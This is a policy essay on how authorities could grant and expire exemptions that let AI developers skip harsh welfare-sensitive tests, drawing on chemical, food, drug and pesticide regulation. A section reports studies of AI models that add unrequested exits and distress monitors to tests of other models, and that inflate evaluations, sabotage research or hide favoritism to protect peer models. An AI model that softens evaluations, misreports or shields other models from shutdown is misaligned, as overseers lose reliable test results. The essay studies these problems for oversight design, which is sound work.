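Even a tightly worded exemption depends on whoever decides whether a developer qualifies. That decision involves three separate checks: whether the application is complete, whether its reasons would excuse the developer from the test if they were true, and whether they are true.

Suppose a developer wants to skip long tests that threaten its model with shutdown. It reports that the model asked to stop in 30 of 60 threatening sessions and 3 of 60 neutral ones. A clerk can confirm that the transcripts are attached, and a testing specialist can judge whether the neutral sessions were a fair comparison. But only someone who runs sessions on the model and examines its training can tell whether the threats cause the requests to stop. An authority that does only the clerk's check will miss dishonest developers, though it will catch careless ones.

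### How European chemicals law divides the work

When the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks that a REACH dossier is complete, it does not assess the quality of the data or of any reasons for omitting a test. Under Article 41, it can separately examine any dossier to see whether the studies meet the requirements and whether the company's reasons for leaving out or replacing a test fit the rules. If they don't, ECHA drafts a decision that gives the company a deadline to supply what is missing.

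ECHA does not check every dossier. The law originally required it to check at least 5% of those in each tonnage band. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised this minimum to 20% of the dossiers submitted by the 2018 deadline. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach that share for substances above 100 tonnes a year and has until the end of 2027 for the rest. The European Commission described 20% as realistic given ECHA's resources, so the size of the agency's staff helped determine the figure.

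Even with a 20% minimum, ECHA can leave four in five dossiers unchecked. A company that omits a study may never be caught, and if ECHA does notice, it usually just orders the company to supply the study it should have submitted from the start. National authorities can impose penalties, but ECHA cannot.

An AI authority could examine every application for a welfare exemption before release. ECHA has to sample because companies have registered tens of thousands of substances, but developers release far fewer frontier models, and only some of those would involve a welfare exemption.

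### What German reviewers found in the dossiers

The Commission raised the minimum partly because of a German review, which shows how much a completeness check can miss. Springer, Herrmann and colleagues did the review, *REACH Compliance* (2015), for the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment on behalf of the German Environment Agency. They collected 1,932 dossiers on older substances that companies made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. They set aside 118, nearly all because the companies had registered the substances as part of a group, and assessed the remaining 1,814.

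The reviewers looked at eight kinds of information, including genetic damage, harm from repeated doses, harm to reproduction and toxicity to wildlife. A decision tree for each kind led to one of four results: compliant, non-compliant, a proposal to test later, or "complex", for cases the reviewers could not settle in a screening.

Of the 1,814 dossiers checked, 58% failed on at least one kind of information, 42% remained undecided, and one passed on everything.

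That result sounds worse than it is, because a single failure was enough to fail a dossier. Between 3% and 28% of dossiers clearly failed on any one kind of information, and most failing dossiers fell short on only one or two kinds. Springer and colleagues call their approach conservative but defend it because these requirements are standard for the chemicals that companies make in the largest amounts.

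Two faults were common. Some companies had tested a material that did not match the substance they registered, without a reasonable explanation, and others had submitted studies that followed no accepted guideline. A completeness check can easily miss both, because a study is present where the form requires one.

The undecided dossiers are more relevant to exemptions. In most of them, the company had used data on another substance or argued that it did not need to run the test, and a decision tree could not be used to judge whether the argument was good. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) describes two further projects that examined these arguments. When a company relied on a similar substance, for example, the researchers checked whether the dossier contained a reliable study of suitable length and named an accepted ground for the similarity, such as a shared chemical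 group. They did not check whether the two substances really behave alike, because that would have required an in-depth scientific analysis of each case.

Many of the arguments failed even this formal check. Some companies gave no justification for a missing study, and others gave one that ignored the rules they were relying on. Depending on the kind of information, 12% to 61% of the data sets fell short, and the reviewers could reach no conclusion on another 12% to 61%. They also judged that 28% of the main studies had used a material that was not equivalent to the registered substance. An AI developer would make the same mistake by testing one version of a model and releasing another.

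The problem also affected smaller-volume substances. For those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt)'s *REACH Compliance* (2020) reports that an average of 24% of entries failed.

These are reviewers' findings, and no authority ruled on them. Oertel and colleagues warn that their methods are not comparable with ECHA's official check. Still, when Springer and colleagues compared their human health results with ECHA's decisions on 31 of the dossiers, the two largely agreed.

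ECHA's figures point the same way but are hard to generalise from, because the agency did not pick most of the dossiers at random. Its director of evaluation reported that it had completed more than 1,000 checks by the end of 2013 and that 69% of the dossiers had failed on at least one point, according to BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. In 2024 it carried out 313 checks, again aimed at dossiers that might have gaps, and sent companies 208 decisions asking for more data, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. The 2024 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations because companies that register the same substance share their data.

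These figures cannot show whether companies in general have improved, because an agency that looks for bad dossiers will find many of them. According to Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports*, ECHA's latest five-year report describes better dossiers, though many substances still await a full evaluation.

### When a company answers an order with an argument

A legal dispute over one study shows what can happen after the authority finds a gap. In 2012, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) ordered Esso Raffinage, a French refining company, to supply a study of a substance's effects on unborn rabbits. The company sent other evidence and argued that this evidence made the study unnecessary. In 2015, ECHA wrote to the French authorities that the company had not complied, and left them to enforce the order.

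The company challenged the letter. The General Court annulled it in 2018, Germany appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeal in January 2021 (case C-471/18 P). ECHA must examine the substitute evidence itself and, if it finds the evidence inadequate, adopt a formal decision through the proper procedure. National authorities punish companies that disobey, but they do not judge whether the evidence meets the requirements.

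The ruling divides responsibility sensibly. An American state attorney general, for instance, can sue a developer for breaking its promises but is poorly placed to decide whether a model's protests excuse a missing test. One expert body should make that decision and give the developer a chance to contest it.

The ruling also lets a company that receives an order submit a new argument in place of the study, which the agency must then consider. More than eight years passed between ECHA's order and the final judgment. An AI developer could use the same tactic to delay testing until its model was no longer commercially viable. Keeping the model under restricted release while the authority considers each new argument would prevent this, because delay would then hurt the developer more than the public.

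Publicity would help too. ClientEarth complains that the European Chemicals Agency withholds the names of companies that have not met their registration obligations, so customers and investors cannot react. An AI authority could publish every exemption application, the decision on it and the developer's name, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

### Food ingredients that companies clear themselves

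American food law has an exemption that a company can grant to itself. Since 1958, a new food additive has needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. This exemption makes sense for vinegar and salt, but a company can also decide that its own new ingredient qualifies, and it need not tell FDA. If the company chooses to notify FDA, the agency replies either that it has no questions or that the notice is inadequate.

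In a 2013 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Neltner and colleagues examined who made the safety judgment in 451 of these notices, which companies sent between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made it in 22.4% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13.3%, and an expert panel selected by the manufacturer or its consultants in 64.3%. No notice relied on a standing panel chosen by an independent party. One person served on 128 of the 290 panels.

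This does not show that the judgments were wrong, and an expert may serve on many panels because they are good at the work. However, the study covers only companies that chose to tell FDA, and those that did not had no outside reader.

In 2022, almost 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, which is made from the seeds of a South American tree. No one has conclusively proved that the flour caused the illnesses. The FDA did not announce until 2024 that there was too little evidence to regard the flour as generally recognised as safe.

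In March 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed FDA to explore ending this route. That September, the government's regulatory agenda listed a proposed rule to make the notices compulsory. Under such a rule, FDA would know which ingredients companies had cleared, but it would still be reading the opinions of experts the companies had picked.

A self-granted welfare exemption would be even weaker. Toxicologists disagree about particular ingredients but mostly agree on what counts as poisoning, whereas philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be harmed at all. A developer could therefore find three respectable philosophers to sign a statement that a test was cruel as easily as three to sign a statement that it was not.

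### Who should grant a welfare exemption, and who pays

A developer should therefore not grant its own exemption, and neither should an auditor it hires. The outside audits that Illinois will require, and those in the pending federal bill, could reveal that a developer dropped a test. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to accept the developer's explanation. Under REACH, a company can indicate which parts of its dossier a qualified assessor has reviewed, but because the company chooses the assessor, ECHA can still examine the dossier itself.

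A public authority is the best candidate to check exemptions, provided someone else can supply the expertise it lacks. It could keep a list of independent assessors, assign one to each application and make the final decision itself. The assessor would do the technical work without having to refuse a client, and officials would not need to be experts in red-teaming.

The developer should pay for the check because it is asking for the exemption, but it should pay the authority. The authority would then pay the assessor a fixed amount whatever the outcome. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, companies pay a fee with each registration and do not get it back if ECHA rejects the dossier, so ECHA earns nothing extra by accepting it. Basing the fee on the developer's revenue would keep it low for small companies.

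An assessor paid through the authority is still not independent if it does other business with the developer. If it sells the same company safety consulting worth ten times the assessment fee, it has a financial reason to please the company. The authority could refuse assessors that have such contracts and bar those it appoints from taking one for a year or two after the assessment, though in a field this small the rule might leave few people to choose from.

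Nobody in this arrangement represents the model's interests. The developer may want the exemption for commercial reasons, and the authority's job is to protect the public. ECHA invites outsiders to send scientific information before it decides on an animal test, and an AI authority could do the same for harsh tests. Welfare researchers could then suggest a gentler method, and safety researchers could explain why it would not work.

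### What an assessor needs to see

An assessor who can only read the application can judge its reasons but can't check its facts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that outside evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper is about dangerous capabilities rather than welfare, but an assessor of exemptions needs all three.

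An evaluator can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator can send messages and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as some of its activations. White-box access is complete and lets the evaluator retrain the model.

| What the assessor has to find out | Records needed | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
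| Whether the developer declared every skipped or softened test | The original test plan, the test code and logs of all runs, including abandoned ones | None |
| Whether threats produce the protests | Transcripts of the threatening and neutral sessions | Black-box, to the exact version |
| Whether the developer trained the model to protest | Training data and a history of changes to it | Grey-box or white-box |
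| Whether a gentler test would work | Results of gentler tests on earlier models | Black-box or deeper, depending on the test |

An assessor can check the protests without repeating the whole experiment. In the earlier example, the model asked to stop in half of the threatening sessions and a twentieth of the neutral ones. Suppose the assessor runs ten new threatening sessions and accepts the claim if the model asks to stop in at least three. If the developer reported honestly, the claim passes about 95% of the time. If the developer invented the difference and threats produce no more requests than neutral messages, it passes about 1% of the time. Even if each session harms the model, the harm from ten is modest.

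Rerunning the tests cannot expose a developer that trained its model to protest, because the model will protest for the assessor too. Only the training records can show whether this happened, and developers guard them closely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker, and that one who works for several companies may carry secrets between them. To reduce these risks, they suggest temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, logs of everything evaluators do and legal agreements on confidentiality.

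Time may be the hardest thing for a welfare assessor to get. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. In five days, a welfare assessor could rerun ten sessions but could hardly search a training history. The law should therefore set a minimum assessment period and forbid full release until it ends. The developer should also keep the tested version available afterwards so that others can repeat the assessment.

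### Keeping the welfare assessor apart from the release team

Large developers will probably have their own welfare staff, who will notice problems long before an outside assessor arrives. The release team could press these staff to play down distress if it expects the model to pass its hostile tests and wants the tests finished, or to report distress if it expects the model to fail and wants to avoid the tests.

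A rule against only one kind of pressure on the welfare staff would not be enough. The staff should report to someone whose pay does not depend on the release date, such as a board committee, and should have the right to send their findings to the authority unedited. They should also record any objection to a test before anyone knows how the model performs on it. An objection first raised after the model has done badly in three runs deserves suspicion, and the run logs would show the order of events.

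Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee of outside experts who review results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial if patients are being harmed. The company's staff normally do not see those results until the end. A similar committee could watch a long series of hostile sessions for signs of distress and recommend stopping, while the release team learned only that the series had ended early. The developer would still have to supply the missing evidence.

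If welfare staff never talk to the red team, they may object to tests they don't understand or miss an easy change that would make a test gentler. The two groups should discuss how to design a test and then decide separately whether it went too far.

### When AI systems soften the tests

Developers increasingly ask AI models to write and run the tests of other models, so a welfare limit could enter a test without any person choosing it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether models act as though other models can benefit or be harmed. The researchers, who are affiliated with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, observed five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings. In one setting, a model managed another AI agent that was receiving hostile comments on its code.

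In the setting closest to safety testing, each model received one prompt to design and build an experiment that might be bad for the model being tested. Some experiments involved giving the model being tested an impossible task, and others involved making it false promises. The prompts contained no request for protections and no hint that the welfare of the model being tested was at stake.

The models sometimes added protections anyway, Opus 4.8 most often. In experiments with impossible tasks, Opus 4.8 gave the subject a way to leave in 29% of cases, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for Gemini. In 21% of cases, Opus 4.8 built in a monitor that ended the session, or occasionally eased the pressure, once the subject's distress passed a threshold. GPT-5.5 did this in 11% of cases and Gemini in less than 1%. In 15% of cases, Opus 4.8 wrote a message for the subject to read afterwards, explaining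 that the subject had been in an experiment and thanking it.

A message sent after the last measurement does little damage to a test, but an exit option or a distress monitor can ruin one by ending sessions just before the model fails. The developer would then report a clean result from a weakened test, perhaps without knowing it had been weakened.

Several findings are reassuring. The models added protections in only 3% of the experiments that used impossible tasks to measure reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They did so in 33% of the experiments that measured emotional instability and 43% of those in which the user was merely curious to watch a model spiral. On the two tasks the researchers considered most valuable for safety, the models almost never refused, and none secretly sabotaged the research. The researchers stress that they measured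 behaviour consistent with concern for other models and cannot show what caused it.

Other findings suggest that the problem could be worst for frontier models, where testing matters most. Across 66 open models, Opus 4.8 voiced more concern and took more protective action when the subject was larger. When asked to deceive a very small model, it reasoned that this "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". It also protected subjects more often when the user described the work as welfare research than as safety research, so the same test could be harsher or milder depending on how the user presented it.

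An AI evaluator's beliefs about the model it is judging can matter too. In a separate setting where agents competed for resources, Opus 4.8 shared with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, and with an Opus 4.8 agent labelled as GPT-5.5 in 15%. The label made the difference, but Opus 4.8 usually justified sharing as efficient and did not mention the label. Asking an AI evaluator whether it favored a related model may therefore not produce a true answer.

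Cassel and colleagues also cite more worrying results from other researchers. In *Peer Preservation* (2026), Potter and colleagues found that all eight frontier models they tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, through methods such as inflating its evaluation results. Lynch and colleagues (2026) recorded Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaging research that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw consent. They had first inserted words of concern for welfare into Gemini's own response, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do than of what it usually does.

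Developers therefore need to look for undeclared limits whenever a model helps build or run a required evaluation. They can start by comparing the test code with the written plan and flagging every exit, early stop or softened message that is not in the plan. Searching the code for the word "welfare" would miss some of them, because GPT-5.5 seldom used the word and named one of its distress thresholds "safety_stop".

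Testers could plant a failure to catch limits that a reader misses. For example, they could train a copy of a model to begin sabotaging its work at message 200 and have the AI evaluator test it without warning. If the evaluator reports a pass, something probably ended the sessions early or softened them. Testers could also give the model under test a neutral code name, so that the evaluator does not know which model family it belongs to or how large it is.

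An undeclared limit need not count as misconduct. A developer that finds one can remove it and rerun the test, or declare it and apply for an exemption. The same checks would catch human testers who eased off because they felt sorry for a model, since a log of message counts would show that just as well.

### Auditing without an agreed measure of welfare

An assessor could do all this work and still not know whether the model suffers. Xiao and colleagues argue that no current method could tell, and Cassel and colleagues admit that they borrowed human ideas of good treatment and may have counted some things as good for models that are not. Critics could reasonably worry that an official assessment would make a guess look authoritative. Developers might also look for assessors whose preferred measure gave the answer they wanted.

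The authority should ask assessors only questions they can answer. Assessors can establish whether the developer ran the procedure as described, whether certain possible signs of suffering appear only when the model is under threat, and whether training produced those signs. They don't need a theory of consciousness to do this. Their reports should keep to these findings and give no opinion on whether the model suffers. The authority should set the list of accepted signs in advance, for all developers.

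Choosing the signs still requires a judgment about welfare. If the list consists of requests to stop and expressions of distress, a model trained never to complain cannot qualify, however badly the test affects it. Tagliabue and Dung found that many commercial models decline to discuss their own states, so the list could exclude a large share of them. The authority could add signs that are harder to train away as researchers discover them, but at first the exemption would favour models that talk freely about themselves.

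The authority can at least check whether its assessors apply the list consistently. It could give the same ten applications to two assessors who cannot confer, including one for a model that it has had trained to protest. If the assessors disagree on half of the applications, or neither notices that the protests were trained, the list is too loose to support any exemption. Agreement would not prove that the signs track suffering, since both assessors could make the same mistake. This is another reason for every exemption to come with a restricted release.

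## When an exemption ends and what happens then

An exemption that deserved approval in March may not deserve it in December, because researchers may have found a gentler test or the developer may have retrained the model. A sunset ends the exemption on a set date unless the authority grants it again. Lawmakers also use review dates, deferrals and conditional permissions, which can look like sunsets but work differently if nobody acts by the date.

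| Device | What the rule provides | If nobody acts on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | The exemption ends unless the authority grants it again | The ordinary rule returns, so release stops |
| Review date | An official must look at the exemption again | The exemption continues |
| Deferral | The company may supply the evidence later | The company is late, but its product usually stays on sale |
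| Conditional permission | The company may sell while it meets certain conditions, such as finishing a study | The product stays on sale until an authority withdraws permission |

The last column shows what happens by default when an exemption expires, which usually matters more than the length of the term. A one-year exemption that continues by default can last longer than a five-year exemption that ends when its term does.

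### Selling a drug before the final trial

Accelerated approval in American drug law combines a deferral with a conditional permission. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then sells the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or suffer less.

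Patients can gain a lot from this. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. Companies confirm the benefit more often than not. Of the 344 accelerated approvals counted in Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval*, 54% had become full approvals, 13% had been withdrawn and 32% were still open.

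But the evidence is often late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 study by the US health department's inspector general, looked at all 278 applications that FDA's drug centre had granted accelerated approval by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date, and four applications had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent an estimated $18 billion or more on the drugs with late trials between 2018 and 2021.

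A late trial is a bad sign, though it doesn't prove that a drug is useless. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs and found that those with little benefit or with safety concerns at the time of accelerated approval took longer to get full approval. The study probably understates the problem because it left out uses that never got full approval.

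### Twelve years of Makena

In February 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. A trial had found that it reduced births before 37 weeks. The FDA required the company to run a larger trial to find out whether the babies were healthier.

That trial had already begun in November 2009. According to *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019), FDA originally set deadlines of 2016 and 2018 for the two studies it required, but later extended both by two years. The last patient visit was in October 2018. In March 2019 Amag, which then owned Makena, announced that the drug had done no better than a placebo in more than 1,700 women. By then Amag had earned more than $1 billion from it, including $387.2 million in 2017.

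Pink Sheet's *AMAG's Makena* reports that Amag argued that having the drug on the market had made it harder to recruit high-risk American women for the trial. This is plausible, because a woman who can get the drug from her doctor has little reason to risk getting a placebo. Most of the participants were in Russia and Ukraine. Permission to sell the drug had therefore made the missing evidence harder to collect, and the company had less to lose from the delay than it would have without sales.

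FDA then needed another four years to get Makena off the market:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | FDA's outside advisers vote nine to seven to recommend withdrawal |
| 5 October 2020 | FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| 14 October 2020 | The company asks for a hearing |
| 18 August 2021 | FDA agrees to hold one |
| 17–19 October 2022 | FDA holds the hearing |
| 6 April 2023 | FDA withdraws approval of Makena and eight generic versions |

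The later dates come from the Federal Register's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023), which describes the procedure as expedited. Private health plans kept paying for Makena without restrictions after its confirmatory trial failed, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena's Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure*.

The close vote shows that withdrawal was a hard decision for some experts. Makena was the only drug approved for this purpose, and five of the six advisers who practised obstetrics wanted it to stay on the market while researchers gathered more data, according to Amag. With a sunset, FDA could still have listened to them. But the company would have had to ask for a new approval after a failed trial, and any delay would have reduced its sales.

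The FDA sometimes withdraws approval because required studies were never finished. It did so in 2012 for one use of the painkiller Celebrex and in 2016 for the fertility drug Luveris. In both cases, the approval would have continued if officials had not acted.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress tightened accelerated approval in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code section *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, FDA must now set the conditions for any confirmatory study it requires by the day it approves the drug. These can include enrolment targets and a completion date. FDA can also require the study to be under way before approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that a study counts as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and at least some enrolment.

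Companies must now report on their studies every 180 days instead of once a year, and FDA must publish the reports in a searchable form, according to U.S. Code's *Reports of postmarketing studies*. Since 2002, FDA has also had to publish a statement when a company misses a deadline.

Congress also replaced the old procedure for withdrawing an approval. FDA now has to give the company notice, an explanation, a meeting and a chance to appeal in writing. It must also invite public comment, and may have to consult advisers if the company asks. This should take less time than Makena's withdrawal did. But the law still allows, and does not require, FDA to withdraw an approval when a company fails to carry out its study diligently, so a missed deadline does not automatically end the approval.

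The early results are encouraging. Of 11 novel products that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but a vaccine for a tropical disease had a confirmatory study finished or under way, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* (2024). Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue study requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was 59 months late. The inspector general's 2022 count was 35, but it covered drug applications rather than individual requirements, so the fall to 24 may not be a real improvement.

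### Pesticides that nobody could count

EPA runs a similar scheme for pesticides, called conditional registration. It can let a company sell a pesticide before some of the required data exist, if it judges that using the product in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm. The company usually has one to four years to supply the missing data. If the company misses the deadline, the registration does not end automatically, but EPA can cancel it.

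GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) could not determine how many registrations were conditional. EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 registered pesticides (69%) as conditional, but EPA said the true number was far lower. The software could not change a pesticide's status after the company delivered its data, and staff had also used "conditional" for other things, such as a required label change. Twenty managers each tracked about 800 registrations with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory.

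EPA conditionally registered the weedkiller ingredient foramsulfuron in November 2002 and required two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. When EPA reviewed the ingredient in 2012, the company still had not submitted them. In 2001, a company sent EPA a study of how the insecticide acetamiprid affected honeybees, but EPA found in 2012 that nobody there had reviewed it. For a third pesticide, EPA had forgotten to set a due date, so nobody could establish whether the data were late.

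Most companies may still have met their obligations. EPA examined 544 recent registrations and reported that companies had met 96% of the requirements on time, but GAO could not verify this, partly because EPA could not find some of the documents. EPA officials could not recall the later data ever leading them to cancel a registration. Their original judgments may have been sound, or the data may often have arrived too late or gone unread.

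GAO had pointed out the lack of a tracking system in 1986, and EPA had replied that it was developing one. After the 2013 report, EPA standardised how staff recorded registrations and corrected its website, according to EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014). EPA also published a table of the missing data and their due dates, and said the vast majority of companies had submitted the required data.

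### Two European exemptions with an end

The exemption in Article 9 of REACH expires after five years. Until then, a company can make or import a substance for research into products and manufacturing processes without registering it. The company must tell ECHA what the substance is, how much it expects to use and which customers will receive it, and can normally begin two weeks later.

ECHA can attach conditions, for example that only trained staff of the listed customers handle the substance, that it never reaches the general public, and that the company collects what is left for disposal when the exemption ends.

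To extend the exemption beyond five years, the company has to apply and show that its research programme justifies the extension. ECHA can add up to five years, or up to ten if the substance is used only to develop medicines or never goes on the market. Without an extension, the ordinary ban on making or selling an unregistered substance applies again, and ECHA doesn't have to prove that the substance is dangerous or that the company did anything wrong.

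Article 46 of the EU's AI Act allows temporary exemptions from the conformity assessment that high-risk AI systems need before sale. A national authority can authorise a particular system in its own country for exceptional reasons of public security, to protect life, health or the environment, or to protect key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exemption postpones only the assessment. Other countries and the Commission have 15 days to object.

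The authorisation must be for a limited period while the company completes the assessment, which it must do "without undue delay". Article 46 sets no maximum, so a slow assessment could keep a temporary authorisation in force for a long time, and an authority that relied on the system might not press the company very hard to finish. The rule for ending use is much clearer for police and civil protection authorities, which can start using a system in an emergency and ask for authorisation afterwards. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

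Article 46 will have little practical use until the duties on high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027. But both articles show that lawmakers can write an exemption that ends without anyone having to prove harm, and American drug and pesticide law did not include one.

### What helped companies finish

The most useful condition for an exemption is probably that a named study has already started. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data on cancer drugs showing that companies won full approval in an average of three years if the confirmatory trial was running at accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it began later. Better drugs or better-organised companies may explain part of this gap. An early start is also no guarantee, since Makena's trial was running before approval too.

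The study also needs a deadline. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at cancer drugs approved on the basis of trials without a comparison group, and found that FDA allowed more than five years for 34.2% of confirmatory trials. China allowed that long for only 2.9%, though most Chinese reports gave no definite period, and in 2023 its regulator proposed a general limit of four years. The paper argues for setting the period drug by drug, since patients with rarer diseases are harder to find.

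That argument has less force for AI. A developer does not have to recruit anyone for a test and can run hundreds of copies of a model at once. It may need a few months to develop a gentler method and check it against earlier models, but releasing a model hardly makes it unavailable for testing. So a fixed maximum would suit AI better than medicine.

Public lists let people outside the authority see which tests are late. The inspector general used FDA's public database to count late trials, and so did Dardouri and DiStefano. For pesticides, GAO had to ask EPA, which did not know how many tests were late. Customers can use a list to avoid products with late tests, and legislators can use it to see whether the authority is enforcing its deadlines, but a list does not force a company to finish testing.

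The main argument for narrowing release automatically is what happened without it. When Makena's trial failed, the company kept its full permission to sell the drug, and it continued selling while the dispute went on. An AI exemption could instead specify what the developer loses on each date, so officials would have to act only if they wanted to give the developer more time.

### One timeline for an AI model

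Expiry dates alone would not be enough for a product that developers replace every few months. If each exemption lasted six months from release and a developer released a new version every four months, each version would be replaced before its exemption expired, and the developer could go years without producing the safety evidence.

An exemption should end on a fixed date or when the developer changes the version, whichever comes first. The developer could apply again for the new version, but only for the time left on the original term. It could get a new term only by completing the missing study. This would be strict on a developer that had trained a genuinely new model, but by then it would have had months to find a gentler test.

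In this invented example, a developer wants to stop testing version 4.2 of its assistant after 50 threatening messages. In return, it limits customers' conversations to 50 messages and stops them from carrying old conversations into new ones. It has already started the named study, which will check whether long runs on a smaller sibling model, combined with readings of the assistant's internal activations, can replace the full test.

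| Date in 2027 | What happens | What customers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The authority grants a six-month exemption for version 4.2 and publishes the study's due date | Version 4.2, up to 50 messages |
| 1 May | The developer replaces 4.2 with 4.3, after a new application and a new check for signs of harm | Version 4.3, same limit, same end date |
| 1 July | Last day to apply for a renewal | No change |
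| 1 August | The study is unfinished and the exemption expires | Version 4.3 for existing customers only |
| 31 August | The wind-down period ends | Version 4.1, which passed every test |
| 20 September | The developer submits the finished study for 4.3 | Version 4.3 without the limit, if the authority accepts the study and the model passed |

The developer should report on the study every month. The 180-day interval in American drug law would put the first report on 31 July, one day before the exemption expired. The study should also cover the version on sale. Otherwise, the developer could finish studying version 4.2 after all users had moved to 4.3.

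The authority could renew the exemption once, for up to another six months, if the developer had made real progress and still had no gentler test to use. If the authority did not answer by 1 August, the exemption would end. That could punish a careful developer for an official's delay, so the 30-day wind-down should apply to everyone, and the authority should be required to explain each missed deadline publicly.

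A legislature in the United States would have to write this default explicitly into the statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while a federal agency is considering a renewal request that the holder made properly and on time. The Act's definition of a licence includes a statutory exemption. Without an explicit default, a developer could file its request on 1 July and keep selling until the agency decided, however long that took.

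### What expiry cannot undo

FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* acknowledges that, after the drug's withdrawal, some doctors might go on giving patients the remaining supply, and that pharmacies could still prepare versions of it under certain conditions. The remaining supply would eventually run out, but published model weights never do, so the clause in the section on wording rules out exemptions for models that developers intend to publish.

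Ending an exemption can also cause slower problems for products that depend on the exempted one. The eight generic versions of Makena depended on the original's approval and lost their own on the same day it did. The FDA had warned their makers in 2020 that this could happen. Thousands of businesses could build on an AI model, and some, such as a hospital's booking service, might not be able to switch within 30 days. A fallback version helps only if the businesses have checked that their products work with it.

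An exemption's end date is less believable when many customers depend on the model. An official may find it easy to let an exemption lapse for twenty companies but very hard for a service that millions of people use at work. Knowing this, a developer could sign up customers quickly to make officials unwilling to let the exemption expire. REACH partly addresses this by requiring a company that uses its research exemption to list its customers in advance, and by letting ECHA keep the substance from the public. An AI exemption could similarly cap the number of customers, require the developer to tell each one the end date before they sign, and bar customers from building the model into essential services.

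Ending an exemption might not remove a fault that the missing test would have found. Developers often train new models on text that older ones produced, so the fault might already have passed to a successor. The authority could forbid the developer to train new models on the exempt model's output and require it to keep records so that officials could check. It would have much less control over customers who saved the output.

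### Whether short terms cause more harm to the model

People who worry about AI welfare could fairly object that frequent expiry defeats the purpose of the exemption. A developer has to run part of the test to qualify, and if it has to do so again at every renewal, the model may suffer more from the repeated partial tests than it would have from the full test.

If an exemption's terms are badly chosen, renewing it could expose a model to more threatening messages than the full test would. Suppose the full test consists of 60 runs of 300 threatening messages, or 18,000 messages. To get an exemption, the developer runs 60 threatening sessions of 50 messages, and an independent assessor repeats ten of them, for a total of 3,500 messages. If the exemption expired every two months and the developer had to repeat the whole comparison each time, a model on sale for a year would receive 21,000 threatening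 messages.

A renewal can repeat only the checks whose results may have changed. A version whose weights stay fixed should react to threats in October much as it did in April, so its renewal can rely on the old transcripts. The state of research on gentler tests may have changed, but an official can review that without sending the model any messages. The model would receive no new threats, and the total would stay at 3,500.

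A new version needs some new evidence, because retraining can remove the signs of harm or create them. Ten sessions, the same number the assessor used, would usually be enough to show whether the pattern remained. Three versions in a year would take 4,500 messages, 3,500 for the first and 500 for each of the others. Running the full test on all three would take 54,000. If the ten sessions gave a different result from the earlier one, the developer would have to repeat the full comparison or give up the exemption.

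These figures leave out the named study, which may require some long runs on at least one model. They are also based on the assumption that harm is proportional to the number of messages. If most of the harm came from the first few threats in each session, many short sessions could be worse than a few long ones, and the authority would have to count sessions instead of messages. Either way, developers could reduce the total by sharing results, as chemical companies do with animal studies.

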